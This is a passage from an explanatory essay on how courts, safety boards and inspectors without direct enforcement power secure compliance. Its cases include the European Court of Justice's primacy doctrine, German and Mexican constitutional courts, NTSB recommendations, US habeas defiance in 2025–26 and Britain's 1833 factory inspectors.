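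The Dutch constitution already gave treaties of this kind priority over statutes, but the Italian one did not, and the next case came from Italy. In 1962 Italy nationalised its electricity industry and merged the companies into a state body, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, who held shares in one of the companies, refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire, or about €22 in 2020 money (Arena, *De la o factură de electricitate la supremația dreptului european*). His lawyer, Gian Galeazzo Stendardi, persuaded a small-claims judge in Milan to send questions to both the Italian Constitutional Court and the European Court of Justice.

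The Constitutional Court ruled first, in March 1964. It held that a later statute, such as the one nationalising electricity, prevailed over the treaty because the treaty had entered Italian law through an ordinary statute. In July the *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL* (1964) held the opposite. It held that states had limited their sovereign rights by joining, and that European law would mean something different in each country if any parliament could override it with a later statute. The principle that European law prevails over national law is called primacy, and EUR-Lex notes that the treaties still do not contain it.

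Costa gained very little from the ruling. The Court held that two of the four treaty articles he relied on gave individuals no rights, and it interpreted the other two narrowly. It left the unpaid bill to the Italian courts, as the University of Liège's *Le 15e jour* notes, and the nationalisation stood. As in Marbury, the Court announced a large principle while requiring almost nothing of the government. Karen Alter, in *Who Are the "Masters of the Treaty"?* (1998), attributes the governments' mild reaction to their short time horizons. Politicians focused on how a judgment would hurt them before the next election, so the Court could develop the doctrine its judges cared about in cases that did politicians little immediate harm.

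National judges did not accept primacy just because the Court announced it. Italy's Constitutional Court did not let ordinary judges set aside conflicting Italian statutes until 1984, and France's highest administrative court did not accept primacy until 1989. Mańko (2024), in *Costa v Enel judgment*, counts the ruling among the milestones of the Court's early case law, but for its first twenty years it was partly a claim that the Court hoped national courts would accept.

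### Why national judges took part

Weiler argues that national judges enforced the Court's rulings because the system gave them power. A ruling from Luxembourg let even a judge in a minor court refuse to apply an act of parliament, which ordinary judges in most of the six countries could not otherwise do. Burley and Mattli, in *Europe Before the Court* (1993), extend this argument to everyone who worked with European law. Companies got rid of inconvenient regulations, specialist lawyers got clients, professors got a field to teach, and the Court got cases. They call this neofunctionalism, the theory that integration speeds up because private groups and officials pursue their own interests through the new institutions, without governments having planned it. Technical legal language also helped by hiding how political the results were.

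But senior judges already had power, and references to Luxembourg threatened it. Alter's *Establishing the Supremacy of European Law* (2001) therefore treats national courts as rivals. A lower court could escape a higher court's precedent by referring a case to Luxembourg, so supreme courts had reason to discourage references. A German dispute fits her account. In 1985 the country's highest tax court refused to let a taxpayer rely on a European directive, even though a lower tax court had asked Luxembourg in the same dispute and received the opposite answer. The Constitutional Court overturned that refusal in 1987. Alter's theory also explains why national courts accepted European law so unevenly, which is hard to understand if all judges stood to gain.

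Tommaso Pavone's *The Ghostwriters* (2022) disputes that lower judges wanted this power. Pavone interviewed hundreds of judges and lawyers in Italy, France and Germany and studied records of early cases. Most of the judges had learned little European law, had too many cases, and worried about how a reference would look to the superiors who controlled their careers. A small group of lawyers overcame this reluctance. They looked for clients with suitable grievances, sometimes arranged the dispute themselves, and drafted the questions that judges then sent to Luxembourg under their own names. The published judgments did not mention the lawyers' drafting, so a count of references makes the judges look more active than they were.

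Costa's case fits Pavone's account well. The 1,925 lire at stake was too little to be worth suing over, and the Milan judge is unlikely to have consulted two of the highest courts in Europe without prompting. Lawyers have some reason to exaggerate their part in pioneering cases, but judges have no obvious reason to say that somebody else wrote their questions unless it was true. Pavone's findings don't entirely refute Weiler, since a reluctant judge still had to sign the reference and apply the answer, and the prospect of more power may have made that easier. But the findings suggest that an overseer can't count on other institutions to enforce its rulings voluntarily, even when they stand to gain, and may need outsiders to do the work for them.

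### Carrubba's model

These explanations all concern judges and lawyers, and do not explain why governments accept the result. Clifford Carrubba's *A Model of the Endogenous Development of Judicial Institutions in Federal and International Systems* (2009) offers an explanation based on governments' interests. Each government wants the others to obey common rules, such as those on trade, but is sometimes tempted to break them itself. It may obey an unwelcome ruling because it wants the court to keep restraining the others.

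The model, and the closely related one that Carrubba and Gabel set out, make some strong assumptions:

- Governments created the rules to solve a collective action problem, in which all gain if everybody complies but each would rather cheat.
- The cost of complying varies from case to case.
- The court cannot punish anyone. Other governments can, and so can voters at home.
- Everybody acts strategically, so people sue only if they expect to win and to see the government comply, and the court considers whether the government will obey.

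Suppose, for illustration, that the other members' compliance is worth 3 a year to a government, and that it values each year's benefit at 0.8 times the previous year's. Its future benefits are then worth 3 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.8) = 12 in total. If defying a ruling would make the others stop complying, the government will accept a loss of up to 12 to obey it. It will defy a ruling that would make it lose 15, and a court that foresees this will find a reason to rule in its favor. The other governments may not object, because each could one day face a similar loss.

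At first, voters have no particular reason to punish a government for defying an unfamiliar court. As governments keep obeying rulings for their own reasons, public support for the court grows, much as it does in the tolerance-interval model. If defiance would then do the government a further 4 units of harm at home, it will obey rulings that do it up to 16 units of harm, including the one it would previously have defied.

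Carrubba and Gabel leave out this growth of public support to isolate how compliance starts. In their version, the court draws attention to violations, and it collects and shares information about which ones the other governments will tolerate. It can hold governments to what they wanted when they made the agreement but cannot push them beyond that.

This limit is hard to reconcile with Van Gend and Costa, in which the Court announced principles that several governments had argued against. Few European voters in the 1960s followed customs litigation, so if an audience learned to expect obedience, it was probably companies, lawyers and officials. The model seems more convincing about why governments never broke up the system than about how the system came to reach so far.

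The Court's record against governments can overstate its power. Between 1959 and 2000 the Court heard nearly a thousand cases with a government as defendant and ruled against the government in about 80 percent. Carrubba and Gabel describe a hypothetical government that breaks the rules 90 times and would obey an adverse ruling in only 5 of those instances. Plaintiffs foresee most of the cases in which the government would disobey, so they bring only 10, including 5 in which it would obey and 5 in which it would not. The court recognizes 4 of the 5 cases in which the government would disobey and rules for the government in those. The government therefore loses 6 cases and obeys in 5, which makes the court look powerful even though 85 of the 90 violations go uncorrected.

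They suspect that something similar happened in 2003, when France began bailing out Alstom, an engineering company with about 30,000 French employees, without consulting the Commission as European law required. The Commission called the plan illegal but never took France to court, and approved a revised version the following May. One plausible reason it didn't sue is that it feared France would ignore a ruling. Because the Court never ruled, the case doesn't appear in the record as defiance.

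### Whether governments' opinions move the Court

If the Court worries about disobedience, its rulings should shift with what governments want. Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) tested this in *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, using rulings from 1987 to 1997. They inferred what each government wanted from its observations, which are opinions that governments file in cases before the Court. They split cases into separate legal issues, recorded which side won each, and weighted each observation by the filing government's votes in the Council of Ministers, where governments adopt European laws.

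They distinguished two threats. Override means that governments jointly change the law to undo a ruling, which they could do in any kind of case. Noncompliance means that a single government disobeys, which is a danger mainly when a government is a party. In simplified form, their main statistical model is:

```
score = a + b×N + d×G + e×(N×G) + other factors

N = weighted observations for the plaintiff, minus those for the defendant
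G = 1 if a government is a party, 0 if not
```

A higher score means the plaintiff is more likely to win. Extra support from governments raises the score by b when no government is a party and by b + e when one is, so e captures the additional effect of possible noncompliance. Both b and e were positive, and e was generally larger. Carrubba and colleagues conclude that the Court is influenced by the threat that governments will change the law, and more so by the threat that they won't comply. This makes sense, since disobeying alone is much easier than assembling a coalition to change the law.

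They acknowledge that governments may simply back the side with the better legal case, so the Court would often agree with them without fearing any government. One of their results counts against this. When the Commission sued a government, observations supporting the Commission made it more likely to win, but observations supporting the defendant had no statistically significant effect. If observations only reflected legal merit, both should matter. If the Court considers whether other governments would help to enforce a ruling, observations backing the Commission should matter more. This evidence is suggestive, though the insignificant result could also come from having too few cases to detect an effect.

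They also expected the Court to worry less about noncompliance in preliminary references, because there a national court gives the final judgment. This prediction is the closest the study comes to testing whether recruiting national judges protected the Court, and the data did not support it. The estimate pointed the other way but was too uncertain to support a conclusion. There is a good argument that governments find it harder to defy their own judges, but this study provides no statistical evidence that the Court ruled more boldly as a result.

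Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, reanalysed the same data and rejected nearly all of this. They argue that the threat of override was never credible. Overriding the Court's interpretation of a treaty requires every member state to agree to an amendment, and overriding its interpretation of an ordinary European law usually requires a proposal from the Commission and a large majority of governments. They also say that noncompliance activates the legal system, because a government that breaks the rules gives people a reason to sue. In their view, the evidence supports neofunctionalism "in a landslide" over intergovernmentalism, the theory that governments remain in control of European integration.

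Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that Stone Sweet and Brunell had misjudged their theory. They also re-examined the neofunctionalist hypotheses and found no support for them in the data.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A court can rule against governments most of the time, as neofunctionalists stress, and still become somewhat less likely to do so when several of them object. Stone Sweet and Brunell are right that override is difficult, but it does happen. In 1990 the Court held that occupational pensions had to treat men and women equally, which threatened pension funds with huge bills for past service. The governments then agreed on a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that ruled out most claims for work done before the judgment. Larsson finds in *Minoritarian Activism*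 that the governments are often divided, but that backlashes against the Court do happen when they are united enough. This supports a weaker version of the 2008 conclusion, in which the Court has plenty of freedom in ordinary cases and much less when most governments would lose badly.

### When national courts and governments refuse

National judges cannot always make their own governments obey. German courts ordered the state of Bavaria to prepare diesel driving bans so that Munich's air would meet European limits, but Bavaria's leaders refused. The maximum fine was €25,000, and the money went to Bavaria itself. A Bavarian court asked the European Court of Justice whether it should jail officials. Courthouse News reports that the Court's adviser, Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, doubted that jail would work any better. He suggested fining the state repeatedly or making the fines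 payable to someone else, perhaps the campaign group that had sued. In December 2019 the Court allowed detention only where national law clearly provided for it and detention was proportionate.

The method is in more serious trouble when national judges reject the Court's answer. In 2015 the European Central Bank began buying government bonds on a large scale, and a group of Germans complained that this exceeded its powers. The German Constitutional Court sent a preliminary reference to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. On 5 May 2020 the German judges voted seven to one not to follow that ruling. They held that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers, because it had barely examined whether the programme's economic side effects were proportionate to its aims. Germany's Bundesbank would have to stop taking part unless the European Central Bank showed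 within three months that the side effects were proportionate.

Little changed in practice. The central bank supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and the purchases continued. The Commission opened proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government formally affirmed the primacy of EU law. But the refusal came from one of Europe's most respected courts, in a case it had itself referred to the European Court of Justice. The German government could not order the judges to back down, because they had the same independence that makes national courts useful as enforcers.

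Poland's government targeted the national judges who enforced the Court's rulings. It filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its own appointees and set up a chamber that could discipline judges, including some who applied European law. In October 2021 the Tribunal ruled, at the prime minister's request, that central provisions of the EU treaties conflicted with Poland's constitution. Later that month the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for refusing to follow its earlier rulings, as the Swedish research institute SIEPS (2022) recounts. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, over its treatment of asylum seekers. Hungary refused to pay, and the Commission deducted that money too. This coercive power works only because both governments receive large sums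 from the EU budget.

More recent refusals have been quite open. In September 2025 Slovakia's parliament amended the country's constitution so that the constitution takes precedence over EU law on matters of "national identity". *Justice Delayed and Justice Denied* (2025) reviews judgments from the Court of Justice and the separate European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. It finds that politicians, and sometimes top national courts, increasingly contest the two courts' authority, and that they also delay rulings or carry them out only in part.

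Several governments have also evaded a ruling together. In 2022, in a preliminary reference from Austria, the Court held that a state could not keep extending temporary border controls inside the passport-free Schengen area on the basis of the same threat. *What happens after the Court of Justice has given its ruling*, written from the winning side, reports that six countries kept their nearly permanent controls anyway. It adds that the member states and the Commission, which is supposed to enforce EU law, then pushed to amend the border rules to avoid the judgment's consequences.

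## Publicity, public support and the duty to reply

Few voters in those six countries can have followed the Austrian border case, and many who did probably wanted the border checks to continue. Their governments therefore had little to fear at home from ignoring the ruling. An overseer that cannot enforce its rulings can make disobedience riskier by making it more visible, but only if the public cares whether the government obeys.

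### How parliaments evade a constitutional court

Vanberg, in *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), asks how Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can restrain a parliament that has to carry out the court's rulings itself. When the court strikes down a law, parliament usually writes a new one, and the new law may change very little. His model, which he first published in 2001, has three moves:

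1. The governing majority decides whether to pass a law that the court might reject.
2. The court upholds the law or strikes it down.
3. If the court strikes it down, the majority complies or evades, for instance by passing much the same law in different words.

A majority that evades a court ruling keeps most of what it wanted, but voters may punish it. Vanberg's chapter *Transparency and Judicial Deference* gives two conditions for this threat to be serious: the court must have public support, and enough citizens must be likely to learn of the evasion and recognise it as one. He calls the second condition transparency.

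In the compliance condition, transparency raises q and public support raises L. If the court has few supporters, the majority may therefore evade even when everybody is watching.

Suppose judges gain 4 from striking down a law if parliament obeys, lose 6 if parliament evades the ruling, and get 0 from upholding the law. They will strike it down only if they think the chance of compliance is above 60 percent. A parliamentary majority may drop a bill if it expects to lose in court and then have to comply. A court may therefore strike down few laws either because parliament drops bills it expects the court to reject, or because the judges expect parliament to evade their rulings.

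Vanberg's German cases show each condition failing. In 1995 the court held that Bavaria could not require a crucifix in every public elementary school classroom. The ruling was widely known in Bavaria, and many people hated it. More than 30,000 protesters gathered in Munich, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures. The court tried to calm the public by issuing a press release that said it had "misformulated" the ruling's first sentence. Bavaria's parliament then passed a new rule that again put a cross in every classroom. Parents could object, but the school only had to look for a compromise that took the majority's wishes into account. Publicity did not help the court because so many Bavarians sided with their government.

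The other case, over public money for political parties, drew little public attention. The law gave a fixed base amount to every party that had won at least 2 percent of the vote. The court struck this down in 1992 because it made a party's income partly independent of its ability to win support. In 1994 parliament introduced a payment of one mark per vote, plus an extra 0.30 marks for each of the first 5 million votes. The bonus gave a party up to 1.5 million marks and worked much like the old base amount. Fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for the law, and the federal president delayed signing it. But few voters follow party-funding formulas, and the parties that might have alerted them stood to gain. In *Pushing the Limits*, another chapter, Vanberg argues that parties are especially tempted to evade a ruling that affects their basic interests.

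The legislative veto let a single house of the US Congress cancel an agency's decision without passing a law. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983, but Congress wrote legislative vetoes into more than 200 new statutes over the next decade. Agencies presumably accepted these vetoes because Congress would otherwise have given them less power.

Vanberg picked these cases because evasion occurred, so they cannot show how common it is. He also analysed the German court's decisions statistically and interviewed judges and legislators, and concluded that the governing majority's interests, public opinion and transparency all strongly influence how the judges rule. *Signalling non compliance threats*, which covers the court's review of federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015, also finds evidence that the judges choose when to confront the elected branches.

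Transparency is hard to define, though. In 2001 Vanberg defined a transparent environment as one in which evasion would become public and cause a backlash. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) object that this doesn't say precisely what transparency is, and treats it as either present or absent. The definition also assumes the backlash that the theory is supposed to predict. The crucifix dispute was not transparent by this definition, although it was widely known in Bavaria. The later version is more useful because it separates public awareness from public support for the court.

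### Courts that seek attention

Courts can influence how visible their cases are. The German court decides most cases on paper, so a public hearing tends to make news. Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, argues that the judges hold hearings partly to attract this publicity. In one example, the court considered whether the state of Hesse paid its professors unconstitutionally little. Both the state and federal governments wanted to keep the law. The court held a hearing in 2011 and struck the law down the next year. Krehbiel tested the argument on the court's cases from 1983 to 2013 and found that its use of hearings fits an effort to prevent noncompliance. However, judges might also want to hear arguments in person when a case is important, so their motives are uncertain.

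In *When Judges Go Public* (2006), Jeffrey Staton tries to explain together how Mexico's Supreme Court ruled in constitutional cases and which of those rulings it summarised in press releases for the national press. The two choices are related because judges may rule more boldly when they can publicise the result. Staton expects publicity to matter most when a court strikes down elected officials' policies, since people who respect the court can punish officials for disobeying it only if they hear about the disobedience.

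The court promoted one such ruling in the summer of 2000, as Staton (2010) recounts in *Decisions, Case Promotion, and Compliance*. In a dispute over the government's rescue of failing banks after the 1994 peso crisis, the court ordered President Ernesto Zedillo to give the Chamber of Deputies the bank records it wanted. The press would probably have covered such a controversial case anyway. Press releases seem more likely to affect coverage of obscure cases, but reporters may ignore those cases even when a court promotes them.

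Publicity did not protect the Mexican court from retaliation. A government that attacks a court openly and claims voters' backing for it has little to fear from exposure. In 2024, after a large election victory, the governing party changed the constitution so that voters would elect the country's judges, and a new Supreme Court took office in 2025. Nexos' *The Judicial Storm* (2025) also covers how the reforms eliminated the court's chambers and ended "general effects", which had let some constitutional rulings protect people who were not parties to the case.

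### Where public support comes from

Political scientists distinguish diffuse support for a court as an institution from specific support for its particular decisions. A new overseer can earn diffuse support if good decisions produce it, but will have to wait for it if it comes from age and habit.

The best-known comparison is *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts* (1998), in which James Gibson, Gregory Caldeira and Vanessa Baird used surveys from eighteen countries. They asked people, for example, whether it might be better to do away with their highest court if it started making many decisions that most people disliked. The US Supreme Court was not unique in the esteem it enjoyed. People tended to credit courts for decisions they liked more than they penalised them for decisions they disliked. Many of the courts in the sample were new, and satisfaction with decisions was more closely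 tied to diffuse support in the older ones, most likely because they had had time to please one group after another.

On this account, age matters because it gives a court more chances to please people, so habit need not play a large part. This would also fit Epstein and colleagues' claim that a court builds support through a long run of accepted decisions. But the surveys captured each country at only one moment. Older courts are often found in stable democracies, and courts that lose public support may not survive to become old. People who already respect a court may also judge its decisions more kindly, in which case the support comes first.

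Age alone explains too little. The German court opened only in 1951 and became one of the world's most respected, while Mexico's Supreme Court was about two centuries old when politicians remade it. High public support doesn't guarantee obedience either. Krehbiel points out that governments obey well-supported courts in some cases and evade them in others.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

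The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. It can demand evidence while it investigates, but it cannot order anyone to make transport safer. It can only publish its findings and recommend changes.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter collided with a passenger jet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the investigation. Staff recovered wreckage from the Potomac River, analysed the flight recorders and searched several years of flight data for earlier close encounters between helicopters and airplanes. In March the Board issued urgent recommendations about the airport's airspace, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The Board held a three-day public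 hearing in the summer and concluded the investigation at a public meeting in January 2026.

One of the final report's 50 recommendations was to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Simulations indicated that it could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. In July 2026 Congress left for its summer break without reconciling the House and Senate bills on the subject. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that the country was no closer to fixing many of the gaps that had contributed to the crash.

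Under section 1135 of Title 49 of the US Code, the Transportation Secretary must reply in writing to a recommendation from the Board within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none. The Secretary must give a timetable for whatever the department accepts and reasons for whatever it refuses, and the Board makes the replies public. Companies that receive recommendations do not have to reply.

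According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, the Board then tracks each recommendation until it closes it, usually after several years, and anyone can look it up in a database called CAROL. The U.S. Code's *Title 49 Transportation* also requires a yearly report to Congress listing the recommendations to the Transportation Secretary and the Coast Guard that the Board closed as unacceptable, along with each side's explanation. Neither the database nor the report punishes a refusal, but after the next accident, reporters and members of Congress can use them to find out who refused to act and why.

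In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90 percent. The rate was lower for federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, which had also given unacceptable answers to many recommendations that were still open:

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Still open with an unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
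| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 62 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 11 |
| Rest of the Transportation Department | 8 | 0 | 26 |
| **Total for these agencies** | **36** | **7** | **197** |
| Companies, states and others | 77 | 5 | not listed |

A recommendation counts as accepted when the Board decides that the recipient has done what it asked, or something else that serves the same purpose. The 90 percent is a share of only the recommendations closed that year, many of them from earlier years, and excludes those still open. The highway agency therefore had a perfect record in 2025 despite 62 unacceptable answers. Some accepted recommendations required very little. The Board had asked the federal pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging pipeline operators to adopt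 safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding and managing risks. That recommendation counted as accepted once the regulator issued the bulletin.

Longer records look somewhat worse than the 2025 rate. An older article, AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, gives a success rate of almost 82 percent for more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 2000 had ended as unacceptable or been replaced by a new recommendation after another crash. An acceptance rate of around four in five is still impressive for a body that can only recommend. It is harder to say how much credit the Board deserves, because a fatal crash itself puts pressure on agencies and companies.

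The rates also exclude changes made without a formal recommendation. The NTSB counted 356 "safety actions" in 2025, some of them taken during investigations. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with investigators and cut the speed limit approaching stations where the track ends from 15 to 5 miles per hour.

The Board's dispute with the FAA over air tours went on for decades. Some sightseeing flights can operate under the general rules for private flying, which are looser than those for charter companies. The Board asked the FAA to bring all air tours under one set of standards in 1995 and again in 2019, the year it finished investigating a New York helicopter crash in which five passengers drowned. The FAA wanted to keep deciding which flights count as "aerial work", such as photography, and argued that this flexibility was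 best for safety. It added that a 2024 rule already required air tour companies to adopt safety management systems. The Board answered that these systems were no substitute for common standards. In 2025 it closed the recommendation and rated the FAA's response unacceptable, because the FAA was not going to do any more. The FAA gave much the same reply to two related recommendations, so the duty to reply does not guarantee a thoughtful answer.

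A written reply can still be useful because the Board can check it. In 2012 the Board asked the Coast Guard to make its post-accident testing of civilian staff match the federal rules for serious marine accidents. The Coast Guard eventually said that its new policies did this. The Board read the policies and found that they still did not require alcohol tests for civilians, and that the policy for staff who monitor ship traffic allowed only drug tests.

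### US federal courts in 2025 and 2026

Federal judges, unlike the NTSB, can fine or jail people for contempt of court. But they rarely use this power against the government, and the marshals who would make the arrests work for the executive branch. More than two centuries after Marbury, the courts still depend on somebody noticing disobedience and imposing consequences for it.

The immigration detention cases show what happens when defying a court has few consequences. In these habeas corpus cases, detainees ask a judge to rule that their detention is unlawful. Pompilio and Wittes (2026), in *Three Hundred Habeas Cases in Which the Government Has Defied Court Orders*, collected cases from press reports, other rulings and lists that judges had compiled. They also used programs written by Anthropic's AI model Claude to search the available dockets of every federal court, and a person then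 checked each case. By April 2026 they had 300 cases from 20 judicial districts, including 199 from Minnesota and 57 from New Jersey.

The most common violation, in 143 cases, was a court filing that was missing or late, sometimes by only an hour. But in 110 cases the government failed to release somebody on time, and in eight it deported people whom a judge had ordered it to keep in the country. One case could involve several violations. In Minnesota alone, Judge Patrick Schiltz identified 210 violated orders in 143 cases.

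Pompilio reported that the total had reached 1,444 cases by December. Part of the rise reflects better searching, since Pompilio had found 56 more cases within four days of publishing the first list. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), updated in June 2026, lists at least 740 immigration detention cases and 34 others. It includes cases in which judges expressed concern about noncompliance, a looser test than Pompilio's, which required a judge to have found a violation.

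Immigrants filed 100,793 habeas cases between January 2025 and the start of December 2026, according to *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants* (Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo, 2026). The 1,444 are about 1.4 percent of these, but that is not the rate of disobedience, because many of the cases may never have produced an order for the government to break and some violations left no trace on the docket.

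The government has usually blamed administrative errors, lack of notice or miscommunication between its lawyers and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The caseload makes some honest mistakes likely. Reuters' *4,400 Court Rulings Tossed ICE Imprisonments Since October* reported that more than 700 Justice Department lawyers were working on immigration cases and that the department was diverting lawyers who would normally prosecute crimes. But the administration chose to detain people faster than its lawyers could answer their petitions. Pompilio and Wittes argue that explanations which sound reasonable in one case become hard to believe when they recur in hundreds.

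Judges nearly always got compliance in the end. On 23 January 2026 a Minnesota judge ordered ICE to release Alberto Castaneda Mondragon, who was in hospital with skull fractures, tied to his bed and under guard. The government missed the deadline for confirming his release. On 28 January the judge gave it one hour to provide an assurance or face a contempt hearing, and two letters from the government that day apparently satisfied him. Most cases end this way, with no penalty and often without anybody learning who was responsible. Officials who expect this outcome have little reason to obey promptly.

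In New Jersey, Judge Michael Farbiarz demanded an accounting from the government, which brought the 52 violations there to light. His demand was similar to the duty to reply to the NTSB. Another judge, Christine O'Hearn, later called the government's list incomplete.

Judges can also stop taking the government at its word. Courts normally presume that officials acted properly unless clear evidence shows otherwise, which can spare the government from handing over documents or proving its good faith. Just Security counts 90 cases, apart from the immigration detention cases, in which judges distrusted the government's information or statements. O'Hearn wrote in February 2026 that the presumption had been "undeniably eroded" in New Jersey and across the country. Without the presumption, the government may have to produce evidence in cases it could once have won on trust, and judges can impose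 that burden without help from voters or the press.

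## How inspectors turned permission to visit into lasting powers

The judges in New Jersey had to ask the government which of their orders it had broken. An inspector can go and look, which makes disobedience more likely to be noticed if the inspector can get in and knows what to look for. Britain's factory inspectors, its alkali inspectors and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) all began on terms that kept them from seeing much of what they needed to see, and all later won better ones. The British inspectors entered under acts of Parliament, but the IAEA needs the agreement of the state it inspects, so its access is much easier to lose.

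### The factory inspectors of 1833

Parliament had been limiting children's hours in cotton mills since 1802, with little effect. The early laws relied on local magistrates to arrange visits, which they seldom did, and on informers, who could claim half of any fine. Hutchins and Harrison explain in *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911) why few people informed. Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, and a worker who gave evidence against an employer could not find another job in the district. Many adult workers also had reason to keep quiet because they hired the child helpers themselves. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers employed about half of the workers under eighteen.

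The Factories Act 1833 banned children under nine from most textile mills. It limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and 48 a week, and those under eighteen to twelve hours a day. To enforce the Act, the government appointed four inspectors for the United Kingdom, which had about 3,000 textile mills. Some manufacturers had asked for inspectors. The commission that recommended the inspectors said these were chiefly owners who wanted other mills to keep the same hours as their own. Part of the industry therefore had an interest in having the law enforced against the rest.

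On paper the inspectors had considerable powers. They could enter any mill at any hour while it was running and question anybody there under oath. They could make binding regulations, try offenders themselves and fine them between £1 and £20, usually with no appeal. But the king could dismiss them at will, and the Act let their assistants, called superintendents, inspect the counting-house but not the spinning room or any other part of a mill used for manufacturing.

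Proving a child's age was harder. Registering a birth became compulsory in England only in 1837, so a surgeon or physician had to certify that a child looked at least nine. Cow-doctors and dentists signed some of these certificates, and a common fraud was to send a sturdy older child to the doctor and put a younger one to work. Robert Rickards, the first inspector for Manchester, responded by accepting certificates only from surgeons he had chosen. The Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, at first refused to approve this, but the government later gave way. The other inspectors copied Rickards, and in 1844 Parliament made the practice law.

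Young people's working hours were easier to check than children's. Leonard Horner, the best known of the four inspectors, told a House of Commons committee in 1840 that about nine mills in ten were probably keeping to the twelve-hour limit for young people. A mill that ran late had lights in its windows, and its competitors noticed. Nobody outside could tell whether a ten-year-old had already worked a full eight hours, and owners broke the children's limit much more freely. The same inspectors and fines applied to both limits, so the contrast is good evidence that visibility mattered. It isn't conclusive, because the children's limit also cost more to obey. An owner needed extra sets of children to cover a full day.

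Horner took over Lancashire in 1836. He published the rules in newspapers and sent a circular to every manufacturer. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) reports that he then inspected 596 mills in five weeks and began prosecutions against 114 owners. At about twenty mills a working day, most of these visits must have been brief, even if he had help. A visit could still reveal a great deal. In The National Archives' *Extract from a Factory Inspectors report* (1836), an inspector writes that the boys he questioned at Taylor, Ibbotson & Co. all told him they had worked from six on Friday morning until four on Saturday afternoon, stopping only for meals and one extra hour at midnight.

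Convictions did little good because many magistrates were mill-owners or their friends. In 1837 Horner prosecuted Ashworth's of Bolton, although he knew Henry Ashworth socially and the firm had a reputation for kindness. The owners sat beside the four magistrates, who dismissed three charges and imposed the minimum fine of £1 for each of the other three, plus 51 shillings in costs. When Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840, the magistrates acquitted it and fined the father of the child involved instead. People around Rochdale called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy", a sovereign being a £1 coin. Paying the fine was often cheaper than obeying the law, so owners would have broken it even if they were certain to be caught.

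The inspectors had more success with a wider audience. The 1833 Act required them to report to the Home Secretary twice a year, and the government published the reports. *The Times* printed extracts, and members of Parliament quoted them. In 1840 a parliamentary committee took up Horner's complaints about the Lancashire magistrates and called for a ban on mill-owners hearing factory cases. Workers also sent tips. In 1849, after an anonymous message, one of Horner's staff returned to a mill at Earby that had seemed to be in order and found under-age children hidden in the latrines.

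Horner cultivated ministers as well. Cawood credits him with drafting the Factory Act of 1844 for the Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, and Hutchins and Harrison trace its most important sections to the inspectors' suggestions. It changed the inspectors' position as follows:

| | 1833 Act | 1844 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who tries offenders | An inspector or one magistrate | Two magistrates, excluding factory occupiers and their fathers, brothers and sons |
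| Who makes regulations | Inspectors | Home Secretary |
| Where assistants can go | Not into manufacturing areas | Anywhere in the factory |
| Who certifies ages | Any surgeon or physician | Surgeons appointed by the inspectors |
| Time limit for complaints | 14 days | Two months |
| How the twelve-hour day runs | Separately for each young worker, at any time from 5.30 a.m. to 8.30 p.m. | From the moment the first young worker or woman starts, with meals at the same time for all |

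The inspectors lost the two powers that looked most formidable. They had found it awkward to be judges as well as investigators, and the rules the Act gave them were more useful because they made offences easier to see. The rule in the last row of the table probably mattered most. Under the 1833 Act, owners could move young workers on and off the machines all day and tell a visiting inspector that a missing boy was at breakfast. Once everybody's hours ran from the same start and everybody ate together, an inspector could spot offences with little more than a clock. The historian Henry Parris wrote that inspectors played a leading role in "the development of their own powers". *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (Bartrip 1982) reports that this view is common.

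Some owners went back to working young people in relays. In 1849 a new Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, told Horner that it was inadvisable to prosecute these owners for breaching the letter of the Act. Horner replied that relays violated its spirit too, and asked whether Grey was ordering him to stop. Grey answered that he did not intend to interfere with the inspectors' discretion. In 1850 judges ruled that the relays were lawful, and Parliament closed the loophole for women and young people later that year. Horner drafted the 1853 Act that closed it for children.

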